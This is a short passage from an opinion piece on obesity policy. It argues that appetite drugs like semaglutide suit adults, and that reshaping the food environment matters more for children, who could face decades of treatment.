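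For adults who struggle with their weight, appetite drugs don't conflict with changing the food environment, and it would be unkind to withhold a drug that works until the food supply improves. The argument for changing the environment is stronger for children. American doctors can prescribe semaglutide from the age of 12, and a patient who starts then could face decades of treatment to counteract the effects of food that adults chose to sell.
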